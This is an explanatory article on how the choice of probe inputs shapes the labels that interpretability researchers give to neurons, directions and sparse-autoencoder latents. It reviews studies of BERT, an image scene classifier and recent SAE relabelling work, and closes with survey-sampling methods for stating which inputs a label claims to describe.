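# How the choice of probe inputs biases what we conclude a neural network unit computes

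## What a unit is and how it gets its label

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training process sets the numbers in those steps automatically, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers can therefore read every number inside a finished network and still not know what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Much of the work is describing in words what makes one small part of a network respond, such as "legal clauses" or "dogs".

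Researchers usually choose a unit's label by running a collection of inputs, called the probe set, through the network and looking at which ones produce a strong response in the unit. A different probe set can lead to a different label.

### Neurons, directions and latents

Given an input x, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, h(x). In a language model, x is usually one token (a word or part of a word) together with the text before it.

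A neuron is one entry in that list, and its value is called its activation. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give the usual convention for current language models, that a neuron fires on an input if its activation is positive. Other researchers set a higher threshold.

A direction is a weighted sum of the entries of h(x), with one weight per neuron, so it gives one number per input. Researchers often find the weights by training a linear classifier on h(x) to detect some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. They call this classifier a linear probe, but "linear detector" is less likely to be confused with a probe set.

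The latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a little more explanation. An SAE is a second, smaller model that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites h(x) as a sum of a few fixed directions out of a large stock:

h(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is the amount of that direction present on input x. A latent is one direction together with its amount. To compute the amount, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the entries in h(x), adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training pushes down two quantities at once, the squared error of the reconstruction and the total of the amounts, so that on any given input most amounts are zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons.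 The one they studied most closely had 4,096 latents, and they reported separate latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew, among much else. (Which latents appear depends on the data that went into training the SAE.)

Neurons, directions and latents differ in how researchers find them, but each takes an input and returns one number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call any such function a "unit" in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), and the same methods of description apply to all of them.

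### Why one unit may respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

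Superposition is the leading explanation for why some neurons respond to several properties of the input. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained very small networks on artificial data and found that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, provided that each property is rare. Rare properties seldom occur together, so the overlapping directions that represent them seldom interfere. When properties outnumber neurons, there cannot be a neuron for each, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, so some neurons have to respond to several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains geometrically that the architecture fixes the neurons as coordinate axes, while training determines the directions that represent properties, and nothing forces those directions to align with the axes.

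Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four situations, A, B, C and D, occur equally often, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the network has not packed extra directions into its one dimension.

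SAEs are meant to find units with fewer meanings. In the same small model, the neuron whose activations most resembled those of the Arabic-script latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture. Someone reading the neuron's strongest examples could easily have missed the Arabic.

### From probe set to label

The standard procedure has changed little since it was first applied to image classifiers. Researchers run the probe set through the network and record the unit's activation on every input. They sort the inputs by activation and take the highest, which are called the top-activating examples. Someone looks for what these examples have in common and writes it down. This description is the label (called an "explanation" in many papers), and the property it names is the concept. Finally, someone scores the label by checking how well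 it fits the unit's activations, preferably on inputs that weren't used to write it.

For a long time, people read the excerpts themselves. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much weaker model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read excerpts with high activations and wrote a label. It was then given the label and a set of excerpts, without the true activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

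Most later work follows this pattern with variations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it nearly unchanged, drawing examples from about two million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the labelling model a wider spread of examples: up to ten top-activating ones, plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. It then scores the label on other articles, using up to 50 examples where the latent fires and 50 random ones where it does not.

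The source of the inputs varies considerably between studies. Feldhus and Kopf's table of labelling methods includes several general web collections, a set of chatbot conversations, physics papers, and a mix of Yelp reviews and congressional text. Few of the studies treat the choice of inputs as part of the result.

### The notation, and a neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues give a notation that covers nearly all of these procedures. Let f be the unit and let D = {x₁, …, xₙ} be the probe set. The activation vector a lists the unit's activation on each input, aᵢ = f(xᵢ). The concept vector c has an entry cᵢ for each input, which is 1 if xᵢ has the concept and 0 if it does not. These entries may come from an existing labelled dataset, from another model, or from human raters, in which case an entry can be the share of raters who saw the concept. A score is a function s(a, c) of the two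 vectors. The correlation that Bills and colleagues used fits this form, with GPT-4's predictions as c, and so do the evaluations in nearly all the other studies that Oikarinen and colleagues examined.

Many scores require binary values, so the evaluator first converts each activation to 1 ("fires") or 0 ("silent"). A common rule counts the top few percent of activations in D as firing.

Their worked example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat and on nothing else, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose four people propose four labels: "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal". The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all ones. Three scores compare the vectors:

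- The match rate is the share of firing inputs that have the concept, P(concept given firing).
- Sensitivity is the share of inputs with the concept on which the unit fires, P(firing given concept).
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both have the concept and make the unit fire, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

| Label | Match rate | Sensitivity | IoU |
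|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| pet | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| dog | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| cat | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The match rate cannot tell "pet" from "animal", because every firing input is both. Reading top-activating examples and checking that the label fits them amounts to measuring the match rate alone, so it has the same blind spot for labels that are too broad. Sensitivity fails in the other direction and gives "dog" and "cat" full marks. Only IoU singles out "pet". (Whether a score can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow is something that researchers can test systematically.)

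Papers use different names for these quantities. Oikarinen and colleagues call the match rate "recall" and sensitivity "precision", because they treat the unit's firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Some papers instead treat the concept as the truth and the unit as its detector, which swaps the two terms. Bricken and colleagues call the match rate "specificity", but in medical statistics that term means the share of cases without a condition that test negative.

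The confusion matters when one reads results. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 under Bills and colleagues' method, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Given how they define those terms, these figures are a sensitivity of 0.64 and a match rate of 0.50. On their test sentences, the neurons responded to about two thirds of the cases that the labels covered, and about half of the neurons' responses were to cases that the labels did not cover.

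### Three claims in one label

Someone who labels a unit "pets" might mean that it fires on the pets in the probe set. They might instead mean that it fires on pets in any input, including untested ones, or that its firing makes the network more likely to produce something related to pets. People switch between these claims without noticing, even though they require quite different evidence.

A unit's effect on the output is the easiest to separate from the rest. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or keeping count of sentences, and researchers can't tell which from the activations alone. To find out, they have to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

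In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote two labels for each latent they studied in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. One label describes what makes the latent fire, and the other describes what text the model becomes more likely to produce when they turn the latent up. Both labels passed their tests for 215 latents, and for 70.7% of these the two labels differed in meaning. The differing meanings were usually related. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on "progress" and related words and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", and the researchers could not establish a connection. The exact percentage depends on a language model's judgements, reviewed by the researchers, about whether two labels mean the same thing, but the labels differ often enough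 to matter.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found a similar division with a different method. In the early layers of two Gemma models, latents tended to reflect the tokens that activated them and to have almost no direct effect on the next word. In the late layers the pattern reversed, and few latents scored high on both measures. Even a latent's direction does not determine when it fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows that two SAEs can both reconstruct a layer exactly and still contain latents that point the same way but have activation patterns with no similarity.

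The step from "fires on pets in this dataset" to "fires on pets anywhere" is harder to notice, because both claims are about inputs and people usually word them identically. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, warned that any labelling method that relies on a dataset is limited by how diverse that dataset is. OpenAI also cautioned that even its high-scoring labels could do very poorly on text unlike the text they were based on, because the labels only describe a correlation.

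The entries of a and c are values on the inputs in D, so every score depends on D, even when a paper leaves D out of the formula. When the evaluator counts the top few percent of activations as firing, D also determines the threshold, so whether one input counts as firing depends on which other inputs are in D.

If we remove the cat from the six pictures, the unit does not change, but "dog" now has a match rate, a sensitivity and an IoU of 1, the same as "pet". No score computed from the remaining five pictures can separate the two labels. If we instead remove the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" scores as well as "pet".

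The proportions in D matter too, even when nothing is missing. In the data that Bricken and colleagues used, Arabic script made up 0.13% of tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fired, a match rate of 0.81. If the latent kept the same chance of firing on an Arabic token and the same small chance on any other, its match rate would rise to about 0.98 in a probe set with ten times as much Arabic. With a tenth as much, it would fall to about 0.30, so most of the tokens it fired on would not be Arabic.

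## How much a label changes when the probe set changes

The six pictures are an invented example, so we cannot use them to estimate how often labels change in practice. To measure that, researchers have to label the same units of the same network with two or more probe sets and compare the labels. Two studies, one of a language model and one of an image classifier, have done this in some detail, and both found that many units received unrelated labels with different probe sets.

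### A neuron with three descriptions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers that researchers often use as a summary of the sentence, and the team treated each of these numbers as a neuron. (More exactly, the numbers are the final-layer activations at a special marker that precedes the sentence.) They ran four collections of text through the unmodified model, 624,712 sentences in total, and read the top-activating sentences from each collection. One of the neurons they describe is neuron 221:

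| Corpus | Sentences | Top-activating sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events, in sentences that open with a date |
| Random sentences from Wikipedia | 203,736 | No examples published |
| Sentences from online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

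Someone who had only the Quora questions would probably label neuron 221 "song titles". The Wikipedia passages suggest historical events instead: talks about a new football stadium in 2006, a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, a record contract for the band Queen in 2010. The novels suggest a third label. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, many other neurons behave the same way.

### The blind annotation

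People who expect to find patterns in ten sentences can easily see them, so the team tested their own reading. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Each set contained either the top-activating sentences for a neuron, those for a random direction (one with randomly chosen weights), or sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. Two annotators read each set.

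| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.8 of 10 |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.9 of 10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.1 of 10 |

Taking neurons and random directions together, 81% of the top-activating sets of sentences had a pattern, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the patterns are real properties of the sentences. But the top-activating sentences for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons, even though training gave those directions no particular role. A clear theme among a unit's top examples is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses the unit to represent that theme.

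The team also counted the distinct patterns each neuron received across the four corpora, after merging those that meant the same thing, and found an average of 2.5. This figure bears most directly on how much labels change, but it is also the least certain in the study. One set of sentences can show several patterns (one annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions), so some neurons would have received more than one pattern even within a single corpus, and there is no single-corpus average for comparison. The sample may also be smaller than the 25 neurons the team reports, because the published counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25. If these are pairings of a neuron with a corpus, annotators read well under 25 neurons in more than one corpus. The study shows convincingly that labels can change completely between corpora, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

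### Why the patterns differ, and why there are patterns at all

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes, which work together.

One reason a neuron's label can change between corpora is that the corpora occupy different regions of activation space. Each sentence is a point in this space, with its 768 activations as coordinates, and a simple linear classifier could use them to tell with high accuracy which corpus the sentence came from. A neuron's top-activating sentences are the points farthest along one direction. If each corpus forms its own cluster, the farthest points in each cluster lie in different places, and the sentences there are about different things. The search also returns ten sentences from every corpus, even one with no sentences that strongly activate the neuron.

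Merging the corpora often just hides the problem. The team compared the activations of the top ten sentences from each corpus, for every neuron and every pair of corpora. In 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than all ten from the other. The top ten sentences in a merged corpus would then all come from one source, and researchers wouldn't see the pattern from the other.

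Separate clouds explain why the patterns differ, but not why the outermost sentences of a cloud have anything in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to local coherence, meaning that BERT places similar sentences close together. A few neighbouring points at the edge of a cloud will therefore probably share a topic, whichever direction led to them.

To test this, they measured how similar the top-activating sentences were to each other, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the top-activating sentences all come from one neighbourhood, the two distributions of similarity should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004). The overlap was higher for directions with a pattern, as expected, but both values are small, and the difference was not significant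 at the 5% level in either Wikipedia corpus taken separately. Local coherence probably contributes to the patterns, but these numbers are weak evidence for the team's conclusion that it is their main source.

A few unusual sentences also strongly influence the labels. A Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons receive similar labels in that corpus because their top tens share the same few outlying sentences. The effect persisted after the team removed the most outlying 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers alone do not explain it.

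The remaining cause is that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Annotators found patterns in 14% of the sets of random sentences, and the number they found per direction ranged from 0.56 for one person to 1.6 for another. But they found patterns in about 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences, so imagined patterns can account for only a small part of the result.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

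The geometry suggests three ways in which a network might represent a concept, and Bolukbasi and colleagues give each a name:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where the sentences of one dataset lie.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences with the concept form a cluster, and a neuron's direction may happen to point towards it.

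When people use a label without naming a dataset, they imply that the neuron tracks a global concept, one that holds across datasets. "Song titles" is unlikely to be a global concept for neuron 221. Wikipedia has many sentences about songs, and if the neuron tracked songs everywhere, those sentences should have dominated its top activations there too.

To see whether BERT has any global concepts, the team used single words to stand in for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. They called a neuron-word pair monotonic if the count rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. They tested 915 words that were common in all four corpora, which gave about 700,000 pairs.

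| Corpora in which the pair had to be monotonic | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6%, depending on the corpus |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five counts can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, two of which are monotonic, so a random order is monotonic with probability 2/120, or 1.7%. This is the chance baseline for a single corpus, and the single-corpus figures of 22.7% to 29.6% are far above it. The baseline for the 1.9% in the last row, which measures agreement across corpora, is the chance that four random orders are all monotonic. That chance is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million, so the agreement is also far above chance.

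A more demanding baseline accepts the trends within each corpus as real and asks how often they would coincide if they had nothing to do with each other. Multiplying the four single-corpus rates gives

0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278 ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5%, about a quarter of the observed rate. Even this might be too low a bar, since some words could show cleaner trends than others in every corpus merely because they are more frequent. The direction of the trends is better evidence. If rises and falls were unrelated across corpora, only one in eight of the pairs that are monotonic in all four would go the same way in all four. In fact about five in six do (1.6% of all pairs, out of the 1.9%). Some directions in BERT therefore do track the same words in every corpus.

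Only 6% to 8% of the pairs that are monotonic in one corpus are also monotonic in the other three. One small reversal between neighbouring groups disqualifies a pair, so this figure understates how many pairs follow roughly the same trend across corpora. The words that most often passed in all four corpora were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". These have more to do with grammar and style than with subject matter, whereas the labels people write from top-activating sentences are mostly about subject matter.

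### The same neurons in two photo collections

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in images. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". Their two probe sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. In both, people had marked objects and their parts.

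They labelled the neurons with an automatic method called NetDissect. For each neuron, the method finds the areas of the images where the neuron responds strongly, and compares them with the areas that people have marked as "horse", "bed" and so on. The score is the intersection over union of the two areas, summed over the collection. The concept with the highest score becomes the label, provided that the score is above 0.04. In the layer before the output, 123 neurons received a label from both collections. Some examples, with scores in brackets:

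| Neuron | Label from Pascal | Label from ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | potted plant (0.194) | plant (0.082) |
| 318 | TV (0.251) | computer (0.079) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
| 446 | TV (0.086) | pool table (0.193) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |
| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washer (0.043) |

The team counts each neuron's two labels as the same or similar for neurons 9 and 318, and as entirely different for the other four. By the team's count, about half of all the neurons have very different labels, with 60 of 123 (49%) in the main text and 69 of 123 (56%) in the appendix. They do not explain the discrepancy or give a rule for what counts as very different. The 69 include pairs such as "car" and "bus" or "waterfall" and "mountain", which a more lenient reader might call related.

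Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images usually show a person or an animal asleep on a bed in close-up, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. These differences also affected explanations of the network's scene predictions. The team fitted a simple formula to predict the network's choice of scene from the objects in the image. With ADE20k, the formula for "hockey arena" relied on grandstands, goals and ice rinks. With Pascal, it relied on playthings and roads, and the formula for "corn field" gave weight to dogs.

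Neither collection is much like the photographs the network was trained on. As a rough check, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained only the last layer to reproduce the network's original answers, using images from one collection at a time. The retrained networks matched 75.7% of the answers with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore advise choosing a probe set that resembles the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing on several datasets.

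Annotators in the BERT study could write whatever they liked, but NetDissect chooses from the list of concepts that people marked in the collection, and the two collections have different lists. Changing the collection changes both the images and the available labels, so a neuron might receive a new label because the old one is no longer on the list.

### Are the neurons just polysemantic?

Neuron 257 may respond to both tents and buses, with each collection revealing only one of the two. This is plausible because many neurons are polysemantic. Each label would then be true but leave out something important, and a researcher could get a good description by combining them.

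Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether polysemantic neurons could explain the change in labels, using the 69 neurons from their appendix. For each neuron, they looked up the scores of both labels in both collections. Only 7 neurons scored above 0.04 for both labels in the same collection, including neuron 383, which responds to beds and curtains. They concluded that polysemantic neurons do not explain the change.

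The published scores don't quite support so firm a conclusion. Eighteen of the 69 neurons have the Pascal label "bus", "airplane" or "train", and for all eighteen, that word scores exactly 0.0 in ADE20k. This is probably because ADE20k uses other words, since its labels elsewhere in the same results are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". If so, a score of zero for "bus" means only that nobody marked anything in ADE20k with that word. We can't learn from it how the neuron responds to buses, so only half of the test is informative for these neurons.

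More generally, the threshold can hide a neuron's response to one concept when another concept it responds to covers much more area in the probe set. A neuron that responded to every bus and every tent, and to nothing else, would have a "tent" score equal to the area of the tents divided by the area of tents and buses together. If buses covered more than 24 times as much area as tents, this score would be below 1/25 = 0.04, and the neuron would count as a bus neuron that does not respond to tents. Real neurons match concepts much less closely than this (most of the winning scores among the 69 are below 0.1), so a smaller imbalance would have the same effect. To find a neuron that responds to two things, a researcher needs a probe set with a good number of examples of both, which is where the two collections differ most. The number of polysemantic neurons is probably higher than 7, but these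 scores are not enough to tell how much higher.

### Directions learned from two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained linear detectors, which find a direction for a concept rather than a concept for a neuron. They took 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, such as "sofa", "sky" and "person", and trained a separate detector for each concept on each dataset. Both sets of detectors worked well. The average area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector scores an image with the concept higher than one without it, was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal.

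The two directions learned for each concept had little in common. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.087 according to a figure and the published values for the 32 concepts, though the text gives 0.078. The layer has 512 neurons, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 or −0.04, so the learned pairs were only slightly more alike than random ones. The highest cosine was 0.27, for "ceiling". For "sofa" it was −0.01, although the detectors reached 96% and 91%.

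This result is harder to interpret than the one for neurons, although the change looks larger, because two directions can be at right angles and still give the same output on every image. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, a detector that uses only the first and one that uses only the second can have identical outputs and a cosine of 0. Activations in real networks are strongly correlated, so something like this could account for part of the result. One way to check would be to use the Pascal detector to look for sofas in ADE20k, but the published results do not include this test. The cosines do show that a researcher who refers to "the sofa direction" in this network has to say which images it came from.

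### Sparse autoencoder latents

Both studies used networks that are small and old by current standards, and units that often have several meanings. Labels may be more stable for SAE latents, which researchers train to have fewer meanings. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the blind annotation on a current language model, or counted how many latents receive unrelated labels from different corpora. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It relabelled the same latents on several corpora to find out whether label scores are reliable.

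The study used SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, both trained on text from the Pile. Its four probe sets came from the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, and GitHub code, and each contained 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. For each latent and corpus, a language model wrote a label based on up to ten of the passages that activated the latent most. A language model then scored the label on passages from the same corpus.

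Of the 258 Pythia latents that were active in the Pile sample, 68 (26%) were inactive in at least one of the other three samples. A researcher who had only a sample in which a latent was inactive would have had no examples from which to label it. The score comparison covers only latents that were active in all four samples, so it leaves out those that depend most on the type of text.

For the rest, a latent's score in one corpus was a poor predictor of its score in another. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every latent keeps its own score across corpora and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. On the most stable of their four scores, in which a model uses the label to guess which passages activate the latent, the correlation was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus. When a model had to predict the strength of the activation, as in OpenAI's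 method, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.16. These changes in individual latents' scores were not visible in the averages. Pythia's mean on the guessing task stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 in all four corpora.

Scores also agreed poorly when the team drew different examples from a single corpus, so part of the disagreement across corpora is sampling noise. A low score in a new corpus therefore doesn't prove that the unit has a new meaning there.

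The labels themselves are more relevant here. The team turned each label into a list of numbers with a language model and computed the cosine between the labels that one latent received under different conditions:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of the label | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| The examples, within one corpus | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.853 | 0.841 |
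| The corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Changing the corpus altered the labels the most, slightly more than replacing Google's Gemini Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the labelling model. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all these similarities as high, but they give no figure for labels of unrelated latents, and the models that compute such similarities often give high scores to barely related sentences. A similarity of 0.84 could therefore mean that the labels mean nearly the same thing or that many of them describe different things. The order of the rows is informative and agrees with the older studies, but we can't tell how much the labels changed.

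An SAE latent's label can change as thoroughly as neuron 221's did. Liu and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B. The public database Neuronpedia has 45 top-activating examples for it from the Pile, and most involve the English word "the". Liu and colleagues tried nearly every token in the model's vocabulary, about 256,000, one at a time. Only 22 activated the latent, and none of these occurs in the 45 examples. They include "inthe" as one word, the Italian "nel" and "nella" ("in the"), and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The most successful label they tested was "Italian prepositional articles", which passed every check on new inputs, both those that should activate the latent and similar ones that should not.

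A list of single tokens can also miss inputs that activate a latent. For another latent in the same layer, none of the 256,000 tokens produced any activation alone. When Liu and colleagues put the word "Despite" in front of each one, 39 of them did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable". Someone using only the single tokens would have concluded that the latent responds to nothing. Liu and colleagues chose these latents as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

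## Stating which inputs the claim is about

When two researchers give the same latent different labels, both may have correctly described how it behaves, but on different inputs that they didn't specify.

Survey statisticians deal with this by naming the people they want to learn about before they contact anyone. For a unit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Name the target population, meaning all the inputs that the claim should cover and how often each occurs.
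2. Name the sampling frame, meaning the inputs that could have ended up in the probe set, such as the articles in one copy of Wikipedia.
3. List what belongs to the population but is missing from the frame.

Inputs missing from the sampling frame cause coverage error. Drawing more inputs from the same frame reduces sampling error, which comes from random selection, but does not reduce coverage error.

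The definition of the population should include how often each kind of input occurs, because match rate and sensitivity are proportions. The Arabic latent's match rate, for example, depends on how much of the text is Arabic, so it is defined only for a specified population.

Researchers often choose probe inputs before deciding which inputs their claim is about. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that in work on image networks, the choice of probe set has depended almost entirely on which datasets come with concept labels. The inputs are then drawn from whatever was available, and readers have to guess which population of inputs the claim covers.

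### Four candidate populations

Most published work on language models makes claims about something like the training text, at least implicitly. Training adjusts a unit only in response to the training inputs, so they are the natural place to look for what the unit learned to do. Many developers do not publish their training data, so researchers use public collections such as the Pile as a substitute. Developers also train chatbots further on conversations and tasks after the initial training on general text, and a set of inputs made of web pages omits that later material.

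**Real user traffic.** An engineer who wants to use a unit as an alarm needs to know how many of its alarms will be genuine in daily use. Web pages are a poor guide to this because people send chatbots half-finished sentences, pasted spreadsheets and long arguments. The best source is the chatbot company's own logs, which outsiders rarely see. Public collections of conversations usually come from people who agreed to share them, and they may ask for different things than other users. Traffic also changes from month to month, so the claim should state when the inputs were collected.

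Some claims are about **rare or hostile conditions**, such as a user trying to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, or a model coming across a password it is not supposed to use. These cases occur in traffic, but if something happens in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing it. Hostile inputs also have no stable frequency, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A single match rate over all attacks therefore means little unless the researcher states how much weight each kind of attack gets. Reporting each kind separately is usually more informative.

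**All possible inputs.** With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token passages, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If every passage counts equally, a match rate describes how the unit responds to gibberish. This population is better suited to claims that do not involve frequencies, such as "no input without a dog makes this unit fire", which one counterexample refutes. Researchers can sometimes test every input in a small subset, and Liu and colleagues came close for one-token inputs by running nearly every token in Gemma's vocabulary. But such tests can reveal little about two-token inputs, as the latent that fired only after "Despite" shows.

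### Match the training data, or use several datasets?

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe set that matches the network's training data. They reason that a description applies only to images from the same distribution as the probe set. They admit that matching the training data is "easier said than done", because few large image collections have concept labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues prefer using several datasets, because common text corpora cover only a narrow range of the English sentences people could write.

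BERT is a good test of the first recommendation, which is to match the probe inputs to the training data. Google trained BERT on English Wikipedia and a collection of online novels, and neuron 221 appeared to respond to different things in each. Matching the training data would exclude the label "song titles", which came from Quora, but would still leave two unrelated labels. Pooling the two sources would often hide one of those labels.

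If a unit gets different labels on different datasets, none of those labels holds everywhere. Even when the labels agree, the researcher knows only that the label holds for those datasets, which may all omit the same kind of input. Computer code, for example, is largely absent from all four corpora that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. An average over several datasets is also hard to interpret, because it describes a population in which each dataset is equally common.

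The two recommendations suit different claims. Data like the training data suits claims about what the unit learned and estimates of how often a label holds on such data. Several datasets suit claims that don't specify a dataset, which include most labels, but they are better for refuting such claims than for confirming them. Neither replaces testing on user traffic or hostile inputs when the claim is about those inputs. A researcher can follow both recommendations by sampling each source of training data separately and reporting a result for each.

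Health researchers face a similar choice. The US survey NHANES deliberately includes more older people than their share of the population. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a diabetes classifier on NHANES data. The classifier's area under the curve was 0.782 for the people in the sample and 0.809 after adjusting to the population's proportions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the two figures measure different things, and Oh and colleagues say the right one depends on what the researcher wants to infer.

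### How much bias the missing inputs cause

Let W be the share of the population that the frame omits. Let A be the average of some quantity in the covered part, and B its average in the omitted part. The average over the whole population is

T = (1 − W) × A + W × B.

A random sample from the frame estimates A, however large the sample is. The bias is the difference between A and T:

bias = A − (1 − W) × A − W × B = W × (A − B).

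The bias is the share of inputs the frame omits multiplied by the difference between the covered and omitted averages. It is zero if the frame omits nothing or if the two averages are equal.

Suppose a researcher samples only from a frame that covers 70% of the inputs on which a unit fires, and the match rate is 0.90 inside the frame and 0.20 outside it. The true match rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69, but the researcher's estimate will be about 0.90, a bias of 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.21. Increasing the sample from 100 firing inputs to 10,000 reduces the 95% margin of error from about 0.06 to about 0.006 but doesn't reduce the bias.

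Because the match rate is a share of firing inputs, W here is the omitted share of firing inputs, which can be much larger than the omitted share of all inputs. If a frame leaves out 1% of all text, and a unit fires on 0.1% of the covered text and 4.2% of the omitted text, the frame is missing about 30% of the unit's firing inputs. Something like this could easily happen with a latent for Arabic script and a corpus filtered to remove most languages other than English. The same probe set can therefore be nearly complete for one unit and badly incomplete for another.

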